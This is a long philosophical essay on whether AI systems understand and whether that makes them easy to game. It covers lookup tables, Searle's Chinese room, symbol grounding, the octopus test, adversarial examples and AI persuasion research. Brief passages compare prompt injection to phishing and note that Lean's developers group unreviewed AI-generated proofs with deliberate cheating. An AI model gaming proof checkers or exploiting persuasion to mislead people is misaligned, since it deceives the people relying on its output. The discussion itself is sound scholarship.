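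Levesque thinks the impossibility matters more than Block allows. He imagines a person in a room who cannot add but has to give the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A lists the answer for every possible combination of twenty numbers, so someone who memorised it could answer correctly without adding. But the book would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it cannot exist. Book B is a pamphlet with a table of single-digit sums and instructions for carrying from column to column. Levesque argues that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard the word "addition".

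Levesque considers whether a book of feasible size could give the right sums some other way. His Book C uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10²⁰ entries. The person still has to combine the numbers one after another and keep track of what to carry, so Levesque says this is also addition, only with a much bigger table of basic sums than the one we learn at school. If the whole answer is too big to look up, a person has to break the problem into parts and put the results together. Levesque concludes that faking an unrestricted conversation must be harder still, and that Searle's Chinese room argument depends on a book that could not exist.

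The argument is convincing for addition but less so for conversation. A book that stored 10²⁰ of the 10²⁰⁰ answers would almost never contain the sum of twenty numbers chosen at random. But people often ask about the same things, such as the weather or their children's homework, so a program with shortcuts for common remarks can do well for a long time without much understanding.

An attacker, by contrast, looks for remarks that the shortcuts do not cover. Levesque's argument is strongest in this case. A program of feasible size that nobody could catch out on any subject would need a compact way of working out what its answers depend on. That is functional understanding, and this conclusion agrees with what Richens and Everitt proved about decisions under changing conditions. Whether such a program would understand anything in Searle's sense is a separate question.

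Even Block's giant table works only under the conditions its builders planned for. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that the test must have a fixed time limit and that the judges must not compare notes, or they might notice that the same table produced all the conversations. The table must also store the delays between keystrokes, because a person would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge could expose a machine that answered both at the same speed.

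McDermott also doubts that the table must be unintelligent. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind. Another program could automatically convert it into a table of all its replies, which would use more memory but reply faster. If the original program was intelligent, McDermott sees no reason to deny that the table is too. Block would say that the thinking took place when somebody filled in the table. McDermott replies that nobody has to fill it in by thinking up replies, so Block's example does not settle whether such a table can be intelligent.

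### Understanding the message and falling for it

In a common confidence trick, a stranger buys a bicycle with a cheque for £200 too much, apologises as if it were a mistake, and asks for the difference back. The seller sends £200, and a week later the cheque bounces. The trick requires her to understand what a cheque is, work out that she has been overpaid, and recognise that an honest person returns money that isn't hers, so it would not work on someone who could not read the stranger's message.

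Phishing emails, which are disguised as messages from a bank or an employer to obtain passwords, also depend on the reader's understanding, just as prompt injection depends on a language model's. Understanding a message makes people and language models vulnerable to deceptions that don't work on simpler systems. It also gives the seller her only chance of noticing that something is odd.

Critics could reply that the seller did not understand enough, because she didn't know that a cheque can bounce after a bank has credited it. That may be true of her, but people who do know this are also deceived when they are tired or in a hurry. And if full understanding has to include knowing that the other person is lying, then the claim that it protects people is true by definition, and we can't learn anything from it about how to build a safer system.

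A trick can also succeed even if it fails on nearly everyone. Suppose an attacker needs only one password and emails 100 employees, each of whom has an independent 2 percent chance of entering a password on a fake page. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

Block describes how easily people overestimate a program. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in about two hundred lines, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. She understood what it printed but was wrong about what produced it.

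Current language models are far more effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

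The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and ordinary people recruited online by 4.7. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a person.

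Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, review their own earlier conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Without those limits, it wrote nearly 300 words at a time. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

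This evidence is about persuasion, not deception, and someone who changes her mind because she has learned a relevant fact has not been gamed. But Hackenburg and colleagues trace much of the AI's advantage to its ability to supply a lot of information quickly. Strong cases usually come with many facts, much as good essays usually contain long words, and a persuader who can produce facts about anything can exploit that link. Knowing the subject helped people only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

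### What could fool a system, and what is likely to

If people count as knowing things despite all this, perhaps we should not demand that machines resist gaming completely either. Vandenburgh argues this using safety, an idea from the theory of knowledge. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. Suppose a clock stopped at 8:14 some days ago, and someone looks at it today at 8:14. Her belief about the time is true, but it isn't safe, because she would have believed the same thing if she had looked a minute later.

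A classifier can usually be right and still be unsafe in this sense. Vandenburgh describes one that detected Covid from chest X-rays partly by the amount of empty space above the patient's shoulders. That space correlated with the disease in the training data because the X-rays of healthy and sick patients came from different collections. Even when the classifier was right about a patient, it could easily have been wrong if the patient had stood differently.

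Vandenburgh argues that adversarial examples are different. Someone could paint a mule to look like a zebra, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras, because nobody there is likely to have done this. In the same way, a hospital can learn from a classifier even if an attacker could fool it, as long as no attacker is likely to gain access to the hospital's images. The hospital can make sure of this by securing its computers, without making the classifier more robust.

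A person's surroundings can also prevent them from knowing something. In a well-known example by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a man drives through an area full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at one of the few real ones. His eyesight is fine, but he could so easily have been looking at a fake that many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn.

The obvious objection is that attackers decide how many fakes there are. Suppose an insurer's program approves 1,000 claims a month, of which 995 are honest and 5 are fraudulent. Because the insurer trusts the program, it is worth finding a way to fool it, and a recipe for doing so spreads online. The next month the program again approves 995 honest claims, but also 305 fraudulent ones. The reliability of its approvals falls from 99.5 percent to about 77 percent, although the program has not changed.

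Vandenburgh accepts much of this. He notes that if attacks become common enough, the system's output no longer gives us knowledge even when the input is honest. He also accepts that a system may need to withstand attacks in general if its owners cannot secure its inputs and its attackers are sophisticated, as on social media. Owners therefore have to consider which attacks would be likely once people rely on the system and its weaknesses become known. These may be very different from the attacks it faces today. Many more people would gain from a false insurance claim than from a false diagnosis of Covid.

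Lean's developers already adjust their advice to the setting. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that the ordinary check marks are enough in everyday work, when everyone is honestly trying to find a valid proof. For prize competitions and marketplaces for proofs, it recommends comparator, because somebody may be trying to cheat. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this second category, along with deliberate fraud.

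## Does the Chinese room show that no program could understand?

Nobody thinks that Lean's kernel understands the proofs it accepts. Programs that converse well enough to seem to understand what people tell them are harder cases. John Searle argued that such a program would not understand anything either, even if all its answers were correct.

### The man in the room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people answer no, even though they haven't been told. Schank's program could also answer no, because its programmers had given it a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that a program like this literally understood the story, and that it explained how people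 understand stories. Searle called this position strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses computers only as a tool for studying the mind.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape alone and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the batches are a script, a story and some questions, and the symbols he returns are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of a native speaker. He also answers questions in English about English stories. People outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

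A computer running the same program does what he does and has nothing that he lacks. Searle concludes that if he doesn't come to understand Chinese by following the program, the computer doesn't either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lays out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
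2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" matters because Searle denies only that running a program is ever enough for understanding. He thinks that machines can understand, because brains are machines, and he accepts that a brain runs any number of programs, under some description. On his view, understanding depends on the physical powers of the brain, much as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of plants. He leaves open whether a different chemistry could also produce understanding.

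He also agrees that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. He says a computer understands a story no more than he understands Chinese.

Others had told similar stories. Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine to the size of a mill, so that a visitor could walk inside and would find only parts pushing on one another. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them speaks.

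### Form and content

Searle gave the argument a more general form in a 1984 book:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Form by itself neither amounts to content nor guarantees it.
4. So no program by itself amounts to a mind or guarantees one.

A program is formal because its rules distinguish symbols by shape, or by an equivalent physical difference in a computer, and never by meaning. The content of a mental state is what the state is about. For example, the belief that it is raining is about the weather, and the weather determines whether that belief is true, whatever language the believer speaks.

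In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle says that once we accept that programs are formal and minds have contents, it follows "immediately" that a program alone cannot constitute a mind. He wrote in Scientific American (1990) that strong AI has "a simple and decisive refutation". The philosopher David Chalmers showed that it is not so simple by parodying the argument. In his parody, following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake, because recipes are formal, cakes are crumbly, and form does not guarantee crumbliness.

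The mistake in the parody is to treat a recipe and baking as the same thing. Similarly, a program lying on a shelf does nothing, but a computer running it is a physical system with millions of interacting parts. Searle can repair his argument by changing the third premise to say that even running a formal program does not guarantee content. But a believer in strong AI will not accept this premise without a reason. Searle's reason is the Chinese room, so his general argument is only as strong as that thought experiment.

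### Who is supposed to understand?

According to the most common objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper. In response, Searle imagines that the man memorises the rules and does all the calculations in his head. The man could then work outdoors, with no part of the system outside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger".

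This response assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland rejects this assumption. When we catch a cricket ball, parts of our brains may solve equations that we could not solve ourselves. Similarly, a process in the man's head might understand Chinese although he does not.

The philosopher David Cole asks what would happen if someone wrote in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The program has to answer, but it won't give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. His memories and opinions have no effect on the replies. Cole infers that if running the program creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to a mind other than Searle's, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against it.

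Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the right answers come out, and whether right answers are enough is what is in dispute. He adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information, so the systems reply may imply that stomachs understand. This comparison is weak, because a stomach doesn't have to keep track of a conversation. Searle can fairly accuse anyone who says that the system must understand of begging the question. But to block his attempted proof that no program is enough, critics only need to claim that the thought experiment doesn't show whether the system understands.

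### Adding a body or a brain

Supporters of the robot reply imagine the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle imagines the man inside the robot too. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. Searle also points out that supporters of the reply concede part of his case, because the reply implies that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

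The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that much. But he objected that putting a man in the robot's head is the wrong way to connect symbols to the world, and its failure does not show that every way would fail. On theories that Fodor and others developed, an internal state is about hamburgers if it has the right causal connection with hamburgers, whether or not anyone inside is aware of it, so the man's ignorance does not matter. Searle rejects these theories because he ties meaning to what a subject could be conscious of. Their disagreement about the robot is therefore mostly about grounding, an issue that also arises for language models that learn from text alone.

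The brain-simulator reply imagines a program that copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes, whose connections correspond to synapses. The man in the room looks up which valves to open, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but not what brain tissue causes, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

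A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet because wetness depends on water. Other properties depend on how a thing's parts work together, which is why a heart made of plastic and metal can pump blood. Chalmers argues that a simulation has any property of the original that depends only on how its parts are organised. The rain example doesn't show whether understanding is such a property.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, challenged Searle with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one by one with chips that respond to the same inputs with the same outputs. You go on speaking exactly as before. Searle seems committed to saying that at some stage you would stop meaning anything by your words, even though you would still insist that nothing had changed.

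### Magnets and slow arithmetic

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland think that Searle relies on our ignorance of how brains produce meaning. They compare his argument to one about a person waving a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves, yet the room stays dark. This doesn't refute the theory, because an arm moves only a few times a second and the waves it produces are invisible. Visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. The Churchlands argue that we might similarly fail to recognise understanding in a man who shuffles symbols by hand.

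The luminous room gives good reason to distrust what seems obvious about the Chinese room, but no positive reason to think that computation can produce understanding. Physicists had independent evidence for Maxwell's theory, but nobody has an equally well-tested theory of understanding. Searle could also reject the comparison, since he had argued in 1980 that a formal program has no causal power beyond producing its next step, whereas a moving magnet has physical effects.

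The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the room an "intuition pump". He complained that the story makes readers picture a simple clerical job and overlook how much such a program would have to contain. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about running even a small present-day language model by hand. To produce one word fragment, a model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 7 billion multiplications and as many additions. If the man in the room did one of each every second, without sleeping, he would need about 220 years for a single fragment and over 4,000 years for a short sentence.

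Dennett also argued that speed is part of intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to react is not intelligent in practice. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems to be right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we don't understand our own languages. The objection about complexity is stronger, but it only weakens Searle's intuition without showing that it is wrong.

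### Other minds

According to the other-minds reply, we judge that other people understand Chinese from what they say and do, so we should judge a computer by the same standard. Searle answers that his question is what we attribute to people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He argues that it can't be just a program and its output, because those could exist without the mental state.

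This answer creates a puzzle about evolution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Natural selection can favour only what affects behaviour. If a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, how did understanding evolve? Searle's defenders could say that evolution selected brains for what they do, and that understanding comes with the chemistry that brains happen to use. That would explain why we have understanding, but understanding would still give us no advantage over a creature that behaved the same way without it, and so would not make us any better at spotting cheats.

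### Do learned weights make a difference?

Schank's team wrote its script by hand, while a language model learns its rules, but this difference doesn't affect the thought experiment. The man can do sums with a list of learned weights as easily as he can follow written rules, and Searle meant his argument to cover anything a computer can run. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) agree with him in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, where they argue that a system that infers its rules from statistics is still only processing signs.

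The Churchlands and the philosopher Andy Clark accept Searle's verdict on Schank's program but not on neural networks. Clark thinks brains depend on "variable and flexible substructures", which programs like Schank's lack and networks may have. This is a reason to expect more from networks, but it doesn't directly answer Searle, because the man in the room could carry out a network's calculations too. Copeland mentions a possible exception. Some theoretical networks have weights with infinitely many decimal places, and no ordinary program can simulate them. The networks people use have rounded weights and run on ordinary computers, so the exception doesn't apply to them.

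Learning does weaken Searle's supporting claim that any meaning in a computer exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. This claim is plausible for Schank's program, because a programmer decided which symbol would stand for a restaurant. Nobody makes such decisions for a neural network, so researchers have to investigate what its internal states track, and they can get it wrong. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a state has genuine content only if it has the right history of natural selection or learning. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, but his theory seems to allow genuine content in a machine that acquired its states by learning.

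We can't settle whether a model understands by asking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT first said that it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. People have made both claims many times, so a model trained on their writing can produce either.

More recent work, such as that by Freeborn and by Keller and Eisenmann in 2026, has focused on what networks learn. Searle could accept much of it, because it is about functional understanding, and he was willing to grant a program any amount of that.

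### An examiner who cannot read the essays

Suppose someone translates one of BABEL's nonsense essays into Chinese, passes it into the room and asks for a mark. The man can't tell that it's nonsense. But the symbols he hands back are, by stipulation, what a competent native speaker would have written, so the essay gets the lowest mark and a complaint that it makes no sense. Such essays fooled e-rater. According to Searle, neither the room nor e-rater has any intrinsic understanding, so the lack of it can't explain why only e-rater was fooled. The room's rules produce different answers when an essay argues something different, whereas e-rater was fooled because its formula took no account of the argument.

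The Chinese room can be gamed. Searle stipulates that it replies as a native speaker would, and native speakers can be flattered, misled and worn down, so the same messages would work on the room. But the stipulation rules out any trick that would fail on a native speaker and work on the room because nobody in it understands Chinese. Critics who blame gaming on a lack of intrinsic understanding need such tricks to exist.

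In a footnote, Searle says that "understanding" normally implies both having certain mental states and those states being true or successful, and that he is concerned only with having them. His argument therefore doesn't address whether a system can be gamed, which depends entirely on how successful the system is.

All this assumes that such a room is possible. The Churchlands give the standard reason for thinking so in their reply to Searle in Scientific American (1990). Nobody knows the function from what people hear to what they say, but if it is computable, some symbol-manipulating machine can compute it. The machine might still be too big to build, as Block's giant lookup table would be. If Levesque is right that a rule book of feasible size must compute its answers instead of storing them, the room has functional understanding of Chinese even though the man has none, and Searle doesn't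 need to deny this.

A critic could instead insist that nothing can answer like a native speaker unless it has intrinsic understanding. Then the room Searle describes is impossible, because no set of rules could produce those answers. This critic can still reject strong AI, which is also false if no such program exists. But the critic needs separate evidence that the program can't exist, and the room provides none, because Searle assumes the program exists.

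The physicist Roger Penrose has tried to supply that evidence using Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is roughly that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Penrose argues from this that human understanding goes beyond anything a program can compute. Chalmers and others dispute the argument. Even if Penrose were right, a limit on which theorems a program can prove would not by itself show a weakness that a dishonest exam candidate could use.

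### One word, two meanings

People who combine the two debates often reason like this:

1. No program understands anything.
2. Anything that does not understand its inputs can be gamed.
3. So any program can be gamed.

The conclusion follows only if "understand" means the same thing in both premises. The table shows how well each premise holds up under each meaning.

| Meaning of "understand" | No program understands | What does not understand can be gamed |
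|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Searle's conclusion, still disputed | False if the room is possible, except for tricks that also work on people |
| Functional | Not supported by Searle's argument | Plausible for broad tasks, false for some narrow ones such as checking proofs |

Neither row makes both premises secure. The argument is persuasive because Searle's room makes the first premise seem true in the intrinsic sense, cases like BABEL make the second seem true in the functional sense, and the change of meaning is easy to miss.

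Searle's argument does not show that a program is easy to fool, because it would apply equally to a program that never made a mistake. If a consultant cites Searle to tell a hospital manager that a diagnostic program does not really understand medicine, she may wrongly infer that it will be easy to fool. To judge that, she needs to know whether the program's answers depend on the disease or on how someone cropped the scan.

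### Fooled by a panda

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco cite a network that mistook an altered image of a panda for a gibbon as empirical evidence that networks do not understand the meanings of what they learn. They wrongly describe the alteration as white noise, when it was tailored to mislead the network.

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco concede that training can make networks better at resisting such attacks, but they say a resistant network would still lack understanding because it would not experience the image as anything.

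That concession undermines their use of the evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, so failing to make the observation must count against the hypothesis, at least slightly. If being fooled is evidence that a network lacks understanding, then resisting the attack must be some evidence that it understands. But if the missing ingredient is experience, and experience makes no difference to whether the attack succeeds, then resisting is no evidence of understanding and being fooled is no evidence against it. The panda example is therefore good evidence about the network's functional understanding, but not about whether the network has experience.

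Garrido-Merchán and Blanco's main conclusion is more cautious than that, namely that we can explain everything present machines do without supposing that they understand, so it is simpler not to suppose it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has pointed out that similar reasoning would count against the idea that people understand, since a brain works by adjusting the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco suspect that human behaviour can't be explained without understanding, but leave that question aside.

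### Would a system notice a trick if nothing mattered to it?

A better argument for a link starts from what makes people suspicious. The fast-food worker in Schneier and Raghavan's example refuses to hand over the contents of the cash drawer, partly because he would probably lose his job. Attackers look for situations the rules don't cover. On this view, noticing that something is wrong in such a situation requires caring about how things turn out. Nothing matters to a program, so it would keep following its rules long after a person would have stopped to ask questions.

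Some philosophers and cognitive scientists have defended similar ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Haugeland held that genuine intelligence requires a capacity for commitment in how one lives. Ziemke argued in 2016 that a robot whose body has to regulate itself at several levels might have a basis for emotion and meaning.

The Chinese room is a counterexample to the strict version of the argument. If a stranger sends in an odd request in Chinese, the room replies as a sensible native speaker would, by asking who wants to know. It does this even though the man inside hasn't noticed anything odd and the rule book has nothing at stake. The room catches the trick because its rules in effect compare the request with what people normally ask, treat a mistake as harmful, and call for a check when something doesn't fit. Engineers can build some of this into a program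 without deciding whether anything matters to the program. A bank's software does a simple version when it holds an unusual payment until the customer confirms it.

Caring can also make people easier to fool. The woman who sold her bicycle sent £200 to a stranger because she cared about being honest. Threats and bribes work only on someone who has something to lose or gain, so they don't work on the software that checks digital signatures.

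A weaker version of the argument may still be true. Giving a system needs of its own, as evolution did with animals, might be the only practical way to keep it alert to situations nobody has listed. Researchers could test this by building systems with and without such needs and comparing how often they catch tricks that are new to both. Searle's argument gives no reason to expect either result, because it allows a program to behave as well as any person.

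## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Searle assumes that the program in his room already answers perfectly, so we can't use his argument to predict when a program will go wrong. Other critics predict that a system trained only on text will eventually make mistakes that reveal its lack of understanding, because text doesn't show what its words stand for. If they are right, someone could try to game such a system with inputs that require knowing what the words stand for.

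### A dictionary with no way in

Suppose a dictionary has these two entries:

- blick: a young wug
- wug: a grown blick

A blick could be a kitten and a wug a cat, but they could just as well be a puppy and a dog, or a calf and a cow. Here the reader already knows what "young" and "grown" mean, but in a dictionary written entirely in an unknown language, each definition leads only to more unknown words, and eventually back to the ones the reader started with.

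In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) made this point with a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Learning Chinese from it as a second language would be very hard but perhaps not impossible, since people have deciphered ancient scripts and secret codes. But codebreakers already know a language and a good deal about the world. Someone learning Chinese from the dictionary as a first language would have nothing to connect the symbols to, and Harnad thought any program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. The symbol grounding problem is how a symbol's meaning can belong to the system that uses it, and not just to the people who interpret it.

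Harnad's own solution starts with the senses. A system can tell two horses apart by comparing copies of the shapes they cast on its sensors. Before it can call both of them "horse", it has to learn which features of those shapes distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. Once it has connected enough names to features in this way, it can learn new names from definitions. For example, anyone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra looks like.

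Harnad was writing about programs that follow explicit rules for symbols. A language model instead represents tokens as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that relations between vectors, like relations between symbols, do not by themselves connect a system to the world.

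### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) turned the problem into an argument about language models. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding e means working out i. Text contains only the e of each pair. When someone says "Open the window!", i involves something outside language, because the speaker wants the listener to do something to a real window.

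In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and gradually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

While A only wants to chat, the octopus does well, because small talk requires little more than coherence. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how to improve it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. At best, it can notice that A uses these words much as she once used "mango" and "nail", and reply as B usually did then, with "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she assumes the writer meant something by it.

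Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. A useful answer depends on what sticks and bears are like, and nothing in the earlier conversations fits. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail the test at this point.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) concludes that "a system that is trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". An attacker can use this prediction about the system's behaviour by asking about situations that the training text doesn't cover.

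### How the prediction has fared

When Bender and Koller described the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models did much better. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. If the story is meant to predict that a system trained on text can't give useful answers about such things, the prediction was wrong.

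But the comparison isn't quite fair to Bender and Koller. If A and B exchanged 10,000 words a day for ten years, the octopus would see 36.5 million words. GPT-3 and its contemporaries were trained on hundreds of billions, thousands of times as many, and that text describes coconuts, ropes and catapults at length, so the catapult is hardly a new situation for them. Most chat assistants were also trained on people's ratings of their answers, and some on pictures, so they have not learned from form alone.

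Some later failures look like the ones we would expect from the octopus story. GPT-3.5 failed to infer that someone can see the popcorn inside a transparent bag, a fact so obvious that people seldom write it down. But if the prediction is only that a system will fail some test, however hard, no number of successes can refute it. Its defenders need to name the tasks in advance, as Bender and Koller did with the bear.

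Researchers were divided even before the current chat assistants appeared. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### What a learner can get from program code

Bender and Koller also imagine a model that trains on a vast collection of programs but never sees what any of them does when it runs. It seems to have no way to learn what the code means. But programmers often include tests in their code, such as

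    x = 3
    assert x == 3

The second line stops the program with an error unless x equals 3. Programmers normally write tests that pass, so a learner who saw many pairs of lines like this could work out that "x = 3" gives x the value 3. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) investigates how much meaning a learner could get from such clues.

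They give their imaginary learner more help than any real text would. It can ask whether two expressions have the same value at a given place in a program, and it always gets a true answer. After finitely many questions, it must label each expression. It succeeds if the labels alone are enough to tell whether any two expressions have the same value at any given place in a program.

The learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. For each expression, it goes through the possible strings of characters in a fixed order, shortest first, and uses the first string with the same value as the label. "2+2" and "1+3" both get the label "4", while "2+3" gets "5". The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself. The learner can then group sums correctly by value, even if it has never seen a set of four objects.

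Difficulties arise when an expression's value depends on its context. Suppose the learner sees programs like this one:

    def leq():
        return 7 < M
    print(leq())

Other programs have a different number in place of the 7. M is the same in all of them, but the learner doesn't know its value, which may be infinite. The learner has to decide whether leq() always has the same value as True. Suppose it has asked about every number up to 1,000,000 and the answer was yes each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001, in which case the answer is no from that number on. Wherever the learner stops, some finite M would have produced the same answers as an infinite one, so no method can get every case right.

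Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about English, though they expect its added complexity to make the task harder. Their standard is also strict, because a single error anywhere counts as failure. If the programs only used numbers up to a million, the learner could find M with about 20 questions by halving the range each time.

The negative result has less to do with text than with the limits of finite evidence. A learner who could run these programs and see what they print would get exactly the same information as from the questions, because the program prints "True" precisely when leq() has the same value as True. That learner couldn't rule out an infinite M either, unless it could look M up. No finite amount of evidence settles the question, for that learner or for people.

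### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus test assumes a word's meaning depends on what it refers to. They defend a conceptual-role account, on which an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to other internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* illustrates the idea with the words "justice", "prime number" and "quark". Nobody learned these by having someone point at an example, and text contains a lot of information about how they relate to other words. On this account, a model's training data can't show whether its states have meaning, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

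The main difficulty, as the blick and the wug show, is that the same relations can fit different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière write that indefinitely many networks are consistent, and that something outside the network has to explain why ours fits our world. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may be just their role in reasoning.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrated this difficulty by imagining a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have said the same things about "water" and drawn the same conclusions from them, yet they would have been talking about different liquids.

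How much this matters in practice depends on how many outside links a network needs. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for a few colours and asked it for the codes of others. GPT-3 did well, so it had apparently learned from text how colours relate to one another and needed only a few examples to connect the whole scheme to the codes.

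### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that words need to refer to things but deny that a speaker needs to have experienced them. In their example, Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false because it was Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same words in the sand would not be saying anything about anyone.

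Luke knows nothing true about Peano that would explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it with the word's history. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. In the same way, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech. Cappelen and Dever also hold that what a word refers to depends on such relations outside the speaker, not on computation inside the speaker. A language model trained on Luke's sentence is at the end of the same chain, so its word "Peano" may refer to Peano too.

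Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this, because a model might not count as a member of the community that uses the word. The most serious objection is that Luke intends to use the name as other people do, and a model may not. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that someone can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about it, so even if reference doesn't require knowledge, it may still require intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that children refer to things without thinking about reference, so reference requires at most an implicit intention. They leave open whether models have one.

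The two sides are partly asking different questions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the standing meaning of a sentence in a language from what a speaker intends to communicate with it. A model's sentence could have a standing meaning in English even if nobody intended anything by it. That would be enough for Mandelkern and Linzen, who ask only whether the words refer, but not for Bender and Koller, who want to know whether a model can work out what people intend.

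### Training that rewards the truth

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state can mean something only if it can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be wrong about fire. A state represents something only if the system uses the information the state carries about it, and evolution or learning gave the state the function of tracking it. For instance, some neurons in the visual system evolved to detect edges, so they are in error when they fire and there is no edge.

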